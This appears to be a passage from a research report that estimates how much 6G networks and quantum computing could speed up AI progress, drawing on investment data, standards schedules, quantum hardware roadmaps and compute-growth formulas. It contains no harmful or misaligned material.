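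A single country can greatly change the public total. MeriTalk, citing QED-C, puts Japan's public investment since 2024 at $7.21 billion. If Japan promised all of that in 2025, it made more than half of that year's new commitments.

Estimates for China differ even more. QED-C reports only $300 million since 2024, while Fortune (2026) mentions a $17.5 billion state-backed fund and PitchBook (2026) estimates state capital at $27.5 billion. These figures can't all measure the same thing. If the largest is right, QED-C's worldwide total is much too low.

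Estimates of private investment vary with what they count. McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge* puts private investment in quantum start-ups at about $12.3 billion in 2025. That is two and a half times QED-C's figure, because McKinsey includes money from capital markets as well as venture capital. Even the larger figure is only 3% of the four technology companies' spending.

Quantum funding kept growing in 2026. Quantinuum, one of the largest quantum computing companies, raised $1.68 billion when it listed its shares in June, twice the $839 million it had raised privately the previous November. PitchBook put total government commitments at more than $60 billion by the middle of the year. AI spending also grew. After reporting first-quarter results, the four technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, which is more per day than Quantinuum raised in its listing.

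### What the money has bought

Funding totals are a poor measure of how much useful computation quantum companies can provide. At the rental prices that Gundlach and colleagues used, a dollar buys at most about 10^5 quantum operations. The $17.6 billion in venture capital and new government commitments from 2025 would therefore buy fewer than 2 × 10^15 operations, about as many as a single NVIDIA H100 performs in a second.

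Investors in quantum computing are paying for research that might make future machines far better, not for computation at today's prices. A modest sum could have a large effect if it led to a breakthrough. But funding brings a breakthrough closer only once scientists and engineers have used it to develop better qubits or algorithms, and some of the money will go into designs that fail.

Huang and colleagues warn that without solid theory, the field could put significant resources into the wrong technologies. Several of them work for quantum computing groups at Google or Amazon, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate this risk.

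### Competition for researchers, chips and public money

Quantum companies compete with AI developers for staff. QED-C says that qualified people are in short supply and that near-term growth will depend on retraining engineers from AI, supercomputing and the chip industry. It particularly wants people who can combine quantum physics with engineering or software.

The number of people involved is small, though. QED-C's regional figures add up to about 16,500 people, including interns, at companies that work only on quantum technology. QED-C reports that the total grew by 14% in 2025, or about 2,000 people. If half of them would otherwise have worked in AI, the AI industry would have lost about 1,000 people worldwide. The figures leave out universities and large companies such as Google and IBM, so the true number could be higher.

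A headcount can also understate AI's loss. If one of the recruits to quantum computing would have found a much better way to train language models, losing that person could matter more than losing hundreds of others. But quantum research trains physicists and programmers who later move to AI, and AI tools can take over some of the engineering work at quantum companies.

Chips are a less likely source of conflict. Quantum companies need some graphics processors to simulate their machines and correct errors, but the 31 Rubin processors that could hold a 40-qubit simulation are a tiny fraction of the number in a large AI data centre. Quantum companies also need factories to make their own processors, but this would affect AI only if those processors were made on the same scarce production lines as AI chips, and in much larger numbers than today.

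Some companies use the same infrastructure for quantum computing and AI. The Japanese technology group SoftBank lets customers reach RIKEN's quantum computers through its AI data centre and has 21 pilot projects under way, according to CBINEWS. The data centre still mainly runs AI.

Governments choose between the two fields more directly. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 ranks quantum technology first among future industries, ahead of AI and semiconductors, according to PitchBook and Fortune. If officials followed that order when dividing a fixed budget, some Chinese AI or chip projects could lose funding.

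In the United States, private companies pay for most frontier AI, so public funding for quantum research takes little money from it. University AI research and chip programmes could lose more. But in 2022 Congress gave the Commerce Department $50 billion for semiconductors, including $11 billion for research, which is nearly as much as all the public money that QED-C counts for quantum technology worldwide. MeriTalk reports that US public investment in quantum technology recently fell by $30 million, so that investment is unlikely to have taken much money from AI or chips.

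## When 6G and useful quantum computers would arrive, compared with AI

A technology can speed up only the AI progress that happens after it arrives. 6G has an agreed schedule up to 2029, and quantum computing has company roadmaps. Forecasts for AI differ by more than twenty years, so the same arrival date can look far too late or very early, depending on the forecast.

### The schedule for the 6G specifications

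3GPP agreed its dates at a meeting in Singapore in June 2026. Qualcomm's *Building the 6G standard* lists the main steps for the radio:

- **March 2027:** 3GPP approves the scope of the work.
- **September 2028:** Engineers stop adding functions to the physical layer, which determines how radio signals carry data.
- **December 2028:** They stop adding functions to the protocols, the rules for exchanging messages between devices and base stations.
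- **March 2029:** 3GPP freezes the code that defines those messages, so manufacturers can finish their software.

IEEE ComSoc's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21 which will specify 6G RAN* (2026) quotes an analyst who points out that each of the main radio groups has only six quarters to specify 6G. This work is easier because 6G reuses much of 5G, including most of its error-correcting codes and the basic structure of its signals.

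In June the 3GPP chairs couldn't agree on how operators should move from 5G to 6G, and postponed the decision until September. Vodafone warned that a September decision would work only if 3GPP stopped deferring choices that affect hardware. Chips take years to develop, so a late choice could delay the first 6G phones even if 3GPP finished the specifications on time. In October operators were still asking for fewer migration options, according to TelecomTV's *Operators urge pragmatic approach to 6G* (2026).

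Governments also have to agree on frequencies. They will discuss them at a conference in Shanghai in October and November 2027.

### When the first networks would open

Qualcomm (2026) gives the most ambitious date. It announced a coalition, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that plans to demonstrate pre-commercial devices and networks in 2028 and launch commercial systems "from 2029 onwards". A 2029 launch would leave manufacturers and operators at most nine months after the final code freeze.

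Durga Malladi, a Qualcomm executive, confirmed the 2029 target in a Korean interview in September with 안 (2026), *퀄컴 "6G, '세계 최초'보다 네트워크 AI 전환이 핵심"*. He also said AI agents on phones and glasses don't need to wait for 6G, because 5G can already support many of them. He expects 6G to matter later, when many agents run constantly and share their work with data centres. Qualcomm hopes to sell 6G chips, so it had no commercial reason to play down the need for them.

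Ericsson expects the first commercial 6G systems in 2030. An IEEE ComSoc blog post puts them in 2031, because the ITU won't finish its formal 6G recommendation until the end of 2030. But operators launched 5G in 2018 and 2019, before the ITU approved the 5G technologies in February 2021. The 3GPP freeze is therefore a better guide to the launch date, and 2030 looks more likely than 2029 or 2031.

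The first launches may also be small. S. P. Kochhar, who heads the Indian mobile operators' association, says in The Tribune's *Full 6G rollout may extend beyond 2030 amid monetisation concerns* (2026) that "something will definitely come up in 2030", but perhaps not a full rollout. He argues that operators will hesitate to buy 6G because no 5G application earns them much extra money. His association wants lower fees and cheaper spectrum, so it benefits from stressing poor returns.

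European operators are cautious too. At the October event, Vodafone's head of research said the company could deploy 6G once the technology was mature enough to fit its normal equipment replacement cycle. A Deutsche Telekom executive said operators were fighting for growth of two or three per cent.

### How long wide use would take

Forecasts of 6G use run from 2031 to 2040:

| Year | Forecast | Source |
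|---|---|---|
| End of 2031 | 180 million subscriptions, about 2% of the total | Ericsson, June 2026 |
| End of 2032 | 590 million subscriptions, about 6% | Ericsson, November 2026 |
| 2035 | 2.4 billion connections | GSMA Intelligence |
| 2040 | More than 5 billion connections | GSMA staff |

The 6% is based on total subscriptions staying near the 9.5 billion that Ericsson expects for 2031. Its June forecast leaves out early 6G subscriptions for vehicles, drones and smart glasses, so the number of connected devices could be higher.

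IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights of Ericsson’s Mobility Report* (2025) called the 180 million figure "highly unlikely" because operators would have less than a year to reach it if they launched in 2031. If they launched in 2030, they would have one to two years.

Ericsson's earlier forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 2019 it predicted that by 2025 there would be 2.6 billion 5G subscriptions and 160 exabytes of mobile traffic a month. The actual figures were 2.9 billion subscriptions and 130 exabytes. MarketBeat's *Ericsson Sees 590 Million 6G Subscriptions by 2032*, an automatically written summary of an Ericsson webinar, reports that the company had expected augmented and virtual reality to take off sooner. Smart glasses are again central to the case for 6G, so people may adopt the network faster than they find new uses for it.

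The later forecasts come from the GSMA, the mobile operators' association. Tomás (2026), in *6G adoption will hinge on operator economics, GSMA Intelligence says*, reports that 5G would still account for around 60% of connections in 2035. Camargos and Bateson (2026), in *The long road towards 6G*, expect 6G to overtake 5G between 2035 and 2037. If both forecasts are right, 6G would have to overtake 5G late in that period, since 2.4 billion 6G connections would be only about a quarter of the total in 2035.

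5G has taken longer than that. It launched in 2018 and had a third of all mobile subscriptions seven years later. Ericsson expects it to overtake 4G by the end of 2027, nine years after launch. If 6G launched in 2030 and grew at the same pace, it would reach a third of subscriptions in 2037 and overtake 5G in 2039.

Early 6G coverage could also go for years without giving phones much of the extra speed. Ericsson expects 6G to cover 20% of the world's population by the end of 2032, helped by technology that lets 5G and 6G share the same frequencies. Qualcomm says operators can add 6G to existing frequencies through software, but need new radio equipment for the wide channels around 7 GHz that provide most of the extra speed.

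Ericsson's traffic forecast is consistent with this. Ericsson expects 6G to carry 8% of mobile data at the end of 2032, when it would have about 6% of subscriptions. The average 6G subscriber would use only about 1.3 times as much data as the average mobile subscriber. People who buy new phones early often use more data anyway, so 6G itself might account for little of the difference.

### What quantum computers can do now

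The most recent result comes from Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion computers. In the press release *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026), the company reports what it believes is the first universal fault-tolerant calculation guided by graphics processors in real time. "Universal" means the operations can be combined to run any quantum algorithm.

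The calculation on its Helios computer worked like this:

1. Helios encoded its logical qubits in two linked error-correcting codes. One of them stores eight logical qubits in a block of 30 physical ones.
2. At seven points during the calculation, Helios measured some qubits and sent the results to an NVIDIA processor.
3. A program on the processor, called a decoder, worked out which errors had probably occurred and returned corrected results.
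4. Helios used each corrected result to choose its next operation. With two possibilities at each of the seven points, the calculation could follow 2^7 = 128 paths.

The decoder has to be quick because the qubits collect more errors while it runs. Decoding quickly enough is easier on a slow trapped-ion machine like Helios than on a much faster superconducting one.

In a separate test, decoding cut the error rate for each layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%, a 15-fold improvement. If errors are independent, a calculation has about an even chance of completing six layers without an error at the higher rate, and about 96 layers at the lower one. The photoresist calculation described earlier needs a billion gates per run. If those gates ran one after another, the error rate would have to fall to about one in a billion, roughly seven million times lower than Quantinuum's result.

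Google has shown how error rates might fall that far. In December 2024 it reported that each step up in the size of its error-correcting code cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used about 100 physical qubits for one logical qubit and had an error rate of 0.143% per round of correction. If the same improvement continued, reaching one error in a billion rounds would take 19 more steps and about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. The 200 logical qubits for the photoresist calculation would then take about 800,000 physical qubits, compared with 105 on the chip in Google's experiment.

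That total depends heavily on hardware quality. If each step cut errors by a factor of 4.28 instead of 2.14, each logical qubit would need about 1,500 physical ones. Codes like the one Quantinuum used need fewer than four physical qubits for each logical qubit, but a block of 30 can't correct enough errors for a long calculation.

### What the roadmaps promise

Several companies have named 2029 or 2030 as the year of their first large fault-tolerant machine:

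| Company | Goal | Date it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google, in 2021 | A useful error-corrected computer | 2029 |
| Quantinuum, in 2024 | A universal, fully fault-tolerant computer | By 2030 |
| IBM, in June 2025 | Starling, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates per calculation | 2029 |
| IBM, in June 2025 | Blue Jay, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates per calculation | 2033 |

IBM's Starling would have enough logical qubits for the light-absorption calculation but could run only a tenth of the gates it needs. If IBM is on time, Blue Jay could run the whole calculation in about 2033. Finding the energy of the ejected electrons would become possible much later, because it takes at least 10^14 gates, 100,000 times more than Blue Jay could run.

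The companies have a mixed record of meeting earlier target dates. In 2020 IBM promised a processor with more than 1,000 qubits for 2023, and it delivered one with 1,121 in December 2023. In 2022 it planned a system called Kookaburra, with more than 4,000 qubits, for 2025. It then switched to smaller, more reliable processors and reused the name for an error-correction module scheduled for 2026. Quantinuum planned to launch Helios in 2025 and did so that November.

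Those earlier goals were mostly to build more or better physical qubits. The goals for 2029 require companies to combine many reliable logical qubits in one long calculation, which nobody has done at that scale. So meeting the old dates is only modest evidence that companies will meet the new ones. They also need optimistic dates to attract investors.

Gartner is much less hopeful about quantum computing for AI. *AI workloads won't run at scale on quantum hardware soon* (Davison, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that no company will run an AI workload at scale on quantum hardware by 2028. Gartner also expects that quantum computers will have too few logical qubits through 2030 to run AI algorithms that make economic sense. Its analyst Chirag Dekate says no peer-reviewed result has shown a quantum advantage on AI work that companies actually run.

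This is compatible with the roadmaps, because Starling would be far too small and slow for the proposed training methods even if IBM delivered it on time. Gartner's forecast is for ordinary business use. A frontier laboratory might try quantum hardware earlier, but it would face the same shortage of logical qubits.

### Whether AI could bring these dates forward

AI already helps decode errors in quantum computers. A neural network can learn from examples to identify the errors that caused a pattern of measurements, including errors that the usual mathematical models describe poorly.

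In 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. It made 6% fewer mistakes than a very accurate but slow method and 30% fewer than a faster one, but it was then too slow to correct a superconducting processor in real time. Quantinuum's new decoder runs on AI hardware, but the company's announcement doesn't describe it as a neural network, so its result is clearer evidence of a benefit from faster chips than from AI models.

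AI can also help calibrate quantum computers. Engineers control each qubit with carefully shaped pulses of light or microwaves. The best settings drift over time, and changing one qubit's settings can disturb its neighbours. Software that learns how the machine behaves can choose the next measurement and update many settings at once. Gartner considers progress in AI-assisted calibration a better sign of useful quantum computing than announcements of larger processors.

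More capable AI could do more, perhaps by designing better codes or finding algorithms that need fewer gates. An algorithm that used a tenth of the gates would let Starling run the light-absorption calculation in 2029, four years ahead of Blue Jay. Quantum chemistry algorithms have already improved by more than a factor of ten.

Still, companies have to make the chips, cool or trap the qubits, and test each new machine. AI that shortened the design work from two years to one would save less than a year overall if manufacturing became the bottleneck. And AI good enough to transform quantum engineering would probably also be good at AI research. Much of the AI progress that quantum computers were supposed to speed up would then happen before they arrived.

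6G has less to gain from AI, because its schedule depends on hundreds of delegates agreeing and on operators replacing equipment. AI can run simulations or draft text for the delegates, but it can't align the interests of companies such as Vodafone and Ericsson. TelecomTV quotes Laurent Leboucher, Orange's chief technology officer, as saying that "3GPP cannot cope with the pace of AI."

### When AI might reach major milestones

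OpenAI has set one of the earliest dates. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a year before 3GPP freezes the 6G code. In September 2026 it said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to finish. The 2028 date is a target, not a forecast. OpenAI itself judged that it had met the earlier goal, and it benefits when investors believe its claims.

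The AI Futures Project relies on measured trends to forecast AI progress. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The research organisation METR measures this length as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. In March 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

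A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so reaching it would take about seven doublings. At the AI Futures rate, models would reach tasks of that length in the second half of 2028. At the slower rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, they would get there in spring 2030, when the first 6G networks might be opening.

This extrapolation is rough. METR considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody knows exactly where the trend stands today. A model that succeeds half the time also can't replace a researcher, and long projects may include difficulties that shorter tests miss.

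The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates. In April and May 2026, it surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. It defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

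The dates differ partly because OpenAI and the panel are forecasting different things. An AI system could automate most AI research in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or architect at some tasks, so both forecasts could be right. But if automated research made progress much faster, AI would probably not need another 22 years to catch up in the other occupations. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

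### How the timetables fit together

The table compares three possible dates for an important AI milestone. The first is OpenAI's target, the second is only an example, and the third is the median expert's date for AGI.

| | Milestone in 2028 | Milestone in 2035 | Milestone in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6G | Specifications unfinished | About a quarter of connections | In wide use for over a decade |
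| Quantum computers | Too small for useful AI work | Blue Jay two years old, if IBM is on time | Almost two decades of development after Blue Jay |
| Chips made with a material found by quantum simulation | None | Very unlikely | Possible |

If AI research is automated in 2028, neither technology can have contributed much. At most, some pre-commercial 6G phones would be on show at the Los Angeles Olympics that summer. Both could still affect later progress, but the AI industry might already be moving much faster by then than it is today.

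If the AI milestone came in 2035, 6G would have been available for about five years, long enough to increase the use of AI on phones and glasses and perhaps bring in some revenue. A quantum computer would have had much less time to contribute. If researchers used Blue Jay to find a promising photoresist in 2033, and the resist took 5 to 20 years to reach production, chips made with it would appear between 2038 and 2053.

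If the AI milestone comes in 2050, there would be time for nearly everything in the optimistic case. Operators might by then be replacing 6G with its successor, and several generations of quantum computers would have followed Blue Jay. Researchers would have had years to test quantum algorithms on real machines, as both Zhao and Gundlach's group hope. But more time helps only if the technology relieves a real limit on AI. A mobile network that carries no training traffic in 2030 will not speed up training in 2050 merely because more people use it. Quantum computing would benefit more from the extra time, because its biggest obstacles are hardware and algorithms, which could improve a great deal in twenty years.

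## How large the acceleration could be

Three searches found no published estimate of how much quantum computing would speed up AI. They did not cover 6G, so an estimate for it may exist.

The most closely related forecast is on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. In November 2025, 97 forecasters there gave a 60% chance to *Quantum-enhanced machine learning by 2040* (isinlor, 2022). Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, expect no meaningful effect on deep learning for a decade or two without a breakthrough. Both could be right, because a quantum computer could do well at one narrow machine-learning task without improving any frontier model.

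*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates the reverse effect, which is how much AI could speed up work on a quantum computer that breaks common encryption. It divides the work into four engineering problems and gives each its own speedup, because a projection in which AI speeds up everything equally is "indistinguishable from assuming the conclusion".

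The estimate below was calculated for this report and is not a published forecast. It treats each way 6G or quantum computing might help separately, and relies on judgement where no source gives a number.

### From a faster part to a faster whole

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a new technology makes 20 of those hours' work go four times as fast. That part now takes 5 hours, so the job takes 85 hours and runs 1.18 times as fast overall. In general, if a share f of the work runs s times faster:

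total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The part that stays the same soon limits the whole:

| Share of the work affected (f) | That part runs 2× as fast | 10× as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005× | 1.009× | 1.01× |
| 20% | 1.11× | 1.22× | 1.25× |
| 55% | 1.38× | 1.98× | 2.22× |
| 99% | 1.98× | 9.2× | 100× |

The 20% and 55% rows match the lowest and highest shares of time that chips spent communicating in the production training jobs described earlier. The 99% row matches the quantum training method that Wolf and colleagues studied, in which an ordinary computer still does one in every 100 gradient calculations.

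The same rule applies to research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a training process that needs two algorithms when AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, because the algorithm AI can't improve ends up using nearly all the resources that training still requires.

### From a faster whole to time saved

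If training runs 10% faster, developers can do 10% more of it in the same time, so they gain 10% in effective compute. They would have reached that level anyway a little later. If effective compute grows g times a year, a one-off gain of m brings every later milestone forward by:

time saved = ln(m) / ln(g) years

For a 10% gain and growth of 5× a year, that is 0.095 / 1.609 = 0.059 years, or 22 days.

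| Growth of effective compute per year (g) | Time saved by a 10% gain | Time saved by a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 38 days | 276 days |
| 5× | 22 days | 157 days |
| 15× | 13 days | 93 days |
| 50× | 9 days | 65 days |

The faster AI is already improving, the less time a given gain saves.

In the estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute grows 4× to 5× a year, and most of the figures for algorithms are 3× to 10× a year. The product is 12× to 50× a year, so a rate of 15× fits recent growth if algorithms would improve at the same speed with or without the extra compute.

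Algorithmic progress may depend on the supply of chips, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. If all algorithmic progress came from such tests, a developer with twice the chips at every date would follow the same path about five months earlier, in algorithms as well as chips. The time saved should then be calculated from the growth of compute alone, which is about 5× a year.

Growth in training compute could also slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives estimates of 4.5× and 2.5× a year for the coming decade. Even the lower rate would multiply compute about 10,000-fold in ten years.

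A more detailed model produces a similar result. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), AI takes about 18 months to go from an automated programmer to a system that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. With 10% more research compute from the start, the pace would be 4.9% higher throughout, and the 18 months would shrink by about 16 days, which is between the 13 and 22 days in the table.

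### Gains that keep growing

A lasting rise in the growth rate is far more valuable than a one-off gain. If the rate rose by a tenth on a logarithmic scale, from 5× to 5.87× a year, a milestone five years away would come 5.5 months sooner, and one ten years away would come 11 months sooner. But to achieve this, a technology would have to add a new gain of about 17% every year on top of the earlier ones.

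Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show how much the growth rate matters. They study the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, as METR measures it, and reason as follows:

1. The length of task depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, and computing power is what limits the number of experiments.
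3. From 2019 to 2025, both the length of task and the amount of compute grew at steady exponential rates.
4. The two growth rates must therefore be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length.

In symbols, d log Y/dt = c × d log(E + C)/dt, where Y is task length, E is compute for experiments, C is compute for training, and c is a constant estimated from past data.

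They then compare a scenario in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its past rate with one in which it follows the company's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. With the slowdown, AI that can do one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

Both dates for the half-the-time milestone may be too late, because task length has grown faster since the study came out. Whitfill and colleagues also checked the forecasting model on only two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Task length rose with compute roughly as they expected, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The forecasting model also assumes that AI researchers could not keep progress going with better software alone.

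Still, a technology that prevented such a slowdown could save years. 6G or quantum computing would have to add to the supply of computation every year as spending on ordinary chips levelled off, and none of the mechanisms proposed so far does that.

### How feedback could enlarge a one-off gain

A small gain could also grow by itself, because better models help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to still better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since early 2025.

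At 9%, the loop has a strength of about 0.59, where 1 is the threshold. A 10% gain in effective compute would lead to further gains of about 6%, then 3%, and so on, for an eventual total of about 26%. If effective compute grows 15× a year, this would save 31 days, compared with 13 from the initial gain alone.

The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers. It relies on Anthropic engineers' reports that Claude made them four times as productive, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. They also think the loop is getting stronger. If it passed the threshold, even a small early gain would keep growing relative to the old path. But AI would then be improving so quickly that the gain might still save little time. If effective compute were growing 1,000× a year, for example, a 10% lead would save 5 days.

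### Estimates for 2030, 2035 and 2040

The table applies both formulas to an AI milestone that would otherwise come in 2030, 2035 or 2040, assuming growth of 5× a year. If growth were 15× a year, all the savings would be about 40% smaller. The chance is the probability that developers will have gained anything from the technology in that way by that date.

| Year | Kind of help | Share of work affected | Speedup of that part | Chance | Time saved if it works |
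|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6G in training | Up to 1% | 5× | Under 1% | Up to 2 days |
| 2030 | 6G through data and revenue | All | Up to 1.001× | 10% | Up to 5 hours |
| 2030 | Quantum training | None | None | Near 0 | None |
| 2030 | Indirect quantum help | None | None | Near 0 | None |
| 2035 | 6G in training | Up to 1% | 5× | 1% | Up to 2 days |
| 2035 | 6G through data and revenue | All | 1.01× to 1.05× | 30% | 2 to 11 days |
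| 2035 | Quantum training | 1% to 10% | Takes almost no time | Under 1% | 2 to 24 days |
| 2035 | Indirect quantum help | 5% to 20% | 1.3× | Under 1% | 3 to 11 days |
| 2040 | 6G in training | Up to 1% | 5× | 2% | Up to 2 days |
| 2040 | 6G through data and revenue | All | 1.01× to 1.10× | 50% | 2 to 22 days |
| 2040 | Quantum training | 1% to 10% | Takes almost no time | 3% | 2 to 24 days |
| 2040 | Indirect quantum help | 5% to 20% | 1.3× | 5% | 3 to 11 days |

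All the chances are judgements. The other inputs come partly from sources.

**6G in training.** No published frontier run uses a radio link, so the best-supported share is zero. The 1% is a judgement that allows for developers one day using some chips reachable only by radio. The fivefold speedup is the ratio of the ITU's higher research target for 6G user speeds to the goal for 5G.

**6G through data and revenue.** The industry forecasts 2.4 billion 6G connections in 2035. If, again, one user in ten paid AI developers an extra $10 a month because of 6G, and half the money went into training, developers would spend about $14 billion more a year on training. That is 2% of the $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. With 5 billion connections in 2040, the increase would be $30 billion a year, or 4% of the same $725 billion.

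The upper figures in the table also allow for useful data from cars and glasses, and for data-centre chips that developers could free up by running some models at base stations. They are generous in one respect, because AI spending will probably be much higher by 2035, so the same revenue would be a smaller share of it. But they could also be too low, because investors rather than customers provide most of the money that AI laboratories spend, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. A dollar of new revenue might therefore lead investors to add several more.

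For quantum training, the upper share of 10% is a judgement. Wolf and colleagues note that real networks can meet the method's dissipation condition early in training, but this isn't guaranteed later. If the method worked only for the first tenth of a run and completed that part almost instantly, the whole run would be 1.11 times as fast.

The 3% chance for 2040 is based on the view of Gundlach and colleagues that this would take a breakthrough. If the chance were 60%, in line with the Metaculus forecast, a saving of 24 days would give an average benefit of about two weeks.

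The 1.3× for indirect quantum help comes from the earlier example of a light-sensitive film that lets EUV machines process about 30% more wafers. The share of chip production that depends on those machines is a judgement. The benefit would be temporary. If quantum simulation led chipmakers to the film a year earlier than they would otherwise find it, the extra chips would matter mainly during that year.

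Multiplying the midpoint of each range by the chance that the effect occurs gives an average saving of about two days in 2035 and a week in 2040, nearly all of it from 6G's possible effect on data and revenue. If every effect reached the top of its range in 2040, the total saving would be 58 days. That total would be about five weeks at 15× a year, or nearly three months with the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

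These ranges leave out discoveries nobody can yet describe. A new quantum algorithm could affect far more than 10% of training, and the chance of that is hard to judge from the failures of existing methods.

### What it would take to save six months

Saving six months would require 2.24 times as much effective compute if it grows 5× a year, or 3.87 times as much if it grows 15×. By the first formula, a technology that only removes waiting or work would have to remove 55% to 74% of the total. With feedback at its estimated strength, an initial gain of 1.75× would eventually be enough to save six months, even at 15× growth.

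6G could not do this by speeding up training. Even removing every communication delay from the production job that lost the most time to them would save just under six months at 5× and about three and a half months at 15×.

6G would instead have to bring in about $1.8 trillion of new revenue a year if developers spent half of it on chips and data centres. That half would supply the roughly $900 billion needed to multiply annual investment of $725 billion by 2.24. Spread over the 2.4 billion connections forecast for 2035, the revenue comes to about $62 a month per connection, on top of what users would have paid with 5G. If each dollar of revenue also attracted two dollars from investors for chips and data centres, the figure would fall to about $12 a month, still more than ten times the $1 average in the earlier example.

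A quantum computer would have to take over most of the training. If it did 90% of the work, it would need to be 2.6 times as fast as ordinary chips of the same cost at 5× growth, or 5.7 times as fast at 15×. For matrix multiplication at today's sizes, quantum computers would have to improve by about 600 million times just to break even, and by about 1.6 billion times to be 2.6 times as fast.

Better error correction could provide part of that. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that reducing the number of physical qubits per logical qubit by some factor increases the number of reliable operations a machine can do per second by that factor to the power of 3/2. A 100-fold reduction would therefore give a 1,000-fold increase. Quantum hardware would still have to improve by a factor of 1.6 million relative to graphics processors, which are getting better too.

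A discovery in chip materials would also need to be much larger than the example in the table. If the light-sensitive film increased the total supply of AI chips by 30%, it would save two months at 5×. Chipmakers would need to use about three such improvements at once, none of which they would have had without quantum computers.

A series of smaller discoveries looks more plausible. A new gain of about 9% every year would bring forward a milestone ten years away by six months. If the gains came from better chips, the chips' computing power per dollar would have to grow by about 62% a year instead of 49%. But quantum simulation would have to start producing results immediately, and large enough machines are unlikely before the 2030s. If the gains began five years from now, they would have to be about 20% a year to save the same six months.

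### Buying ordinary chips with the same money

An extra billion dollars a year would add about 0.14% to the $725 billion planned for 2026. If developers could turn all of it into computation at today's prices, they would save about seven and a half hours, assuming computation grows 5× a year. Even $100 billion, if a 6G rollout cost that much, would save only about a month.

The $17.6 billion in quantum funding from 2025 was 4.3% of what the four large technology companies invested that year. If it had been spent on AI computation instead, it would have saved about 10 days at 5× annual growth, or 6 days at 15×.

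Under a different calculation, the $17.6 billion appears to have a much larger effect. At $3 an hour, it would rent 5.9 billion hours of NVIDIA H100 time. If the chips ran at a fifth of their rated speed, they could do 17 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run. On a trend of 5× growth a year in training compute, a run of that size would be about 21 months ahead of Grok 4.

In practice, nobody could turn the money into training so directly:

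- **The chips may not be available.** Finishing in 90 days would take 2.7 million H100s, nearly twice the capacity of the largest known AI data centre. A buyer in a hurry would have to outbid other AI companies, which would raise prices and take chips from their runs.
- **Chips need buildings and power.** Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.
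- **Most research computing goes into experiments.** In 2024, by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of its models. If a developer divided the new computation in the same way, its final runs would get about 1.7 times the computation of Grok 4's, not 17 times.
- **Researchers cost money too.** Their pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to another estimate in the same paper.
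- **Extra computation has diminishing returns.** By the rule in *Agreements Have a Clock*, 4.3% more research compute raises the pace of progress by only about 2%.

Experiments and researchers produce better algorithms, which make later training runs more efficient. But this benefit is delayed and harder to predict than the size of a training run.

Money spent on quantum research might not otherwise have gone to AI. A government that cancelled a quantum programme could spend the savings on hospitals or return them to taxpayers. Quantum research also has aims that AI chips would not serve, such as better sensors and new medicines.

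If speeding up AI were the only aim, ordinary chips would be the better purchase. Even if only half of the $17.6 billion turned into useful AI computation, it would save about 5 days at 5× growth, within a year or two. Quantum training has a 3% chance of saving at most 24 days, so its expected benefit by 2040 is less than one day.
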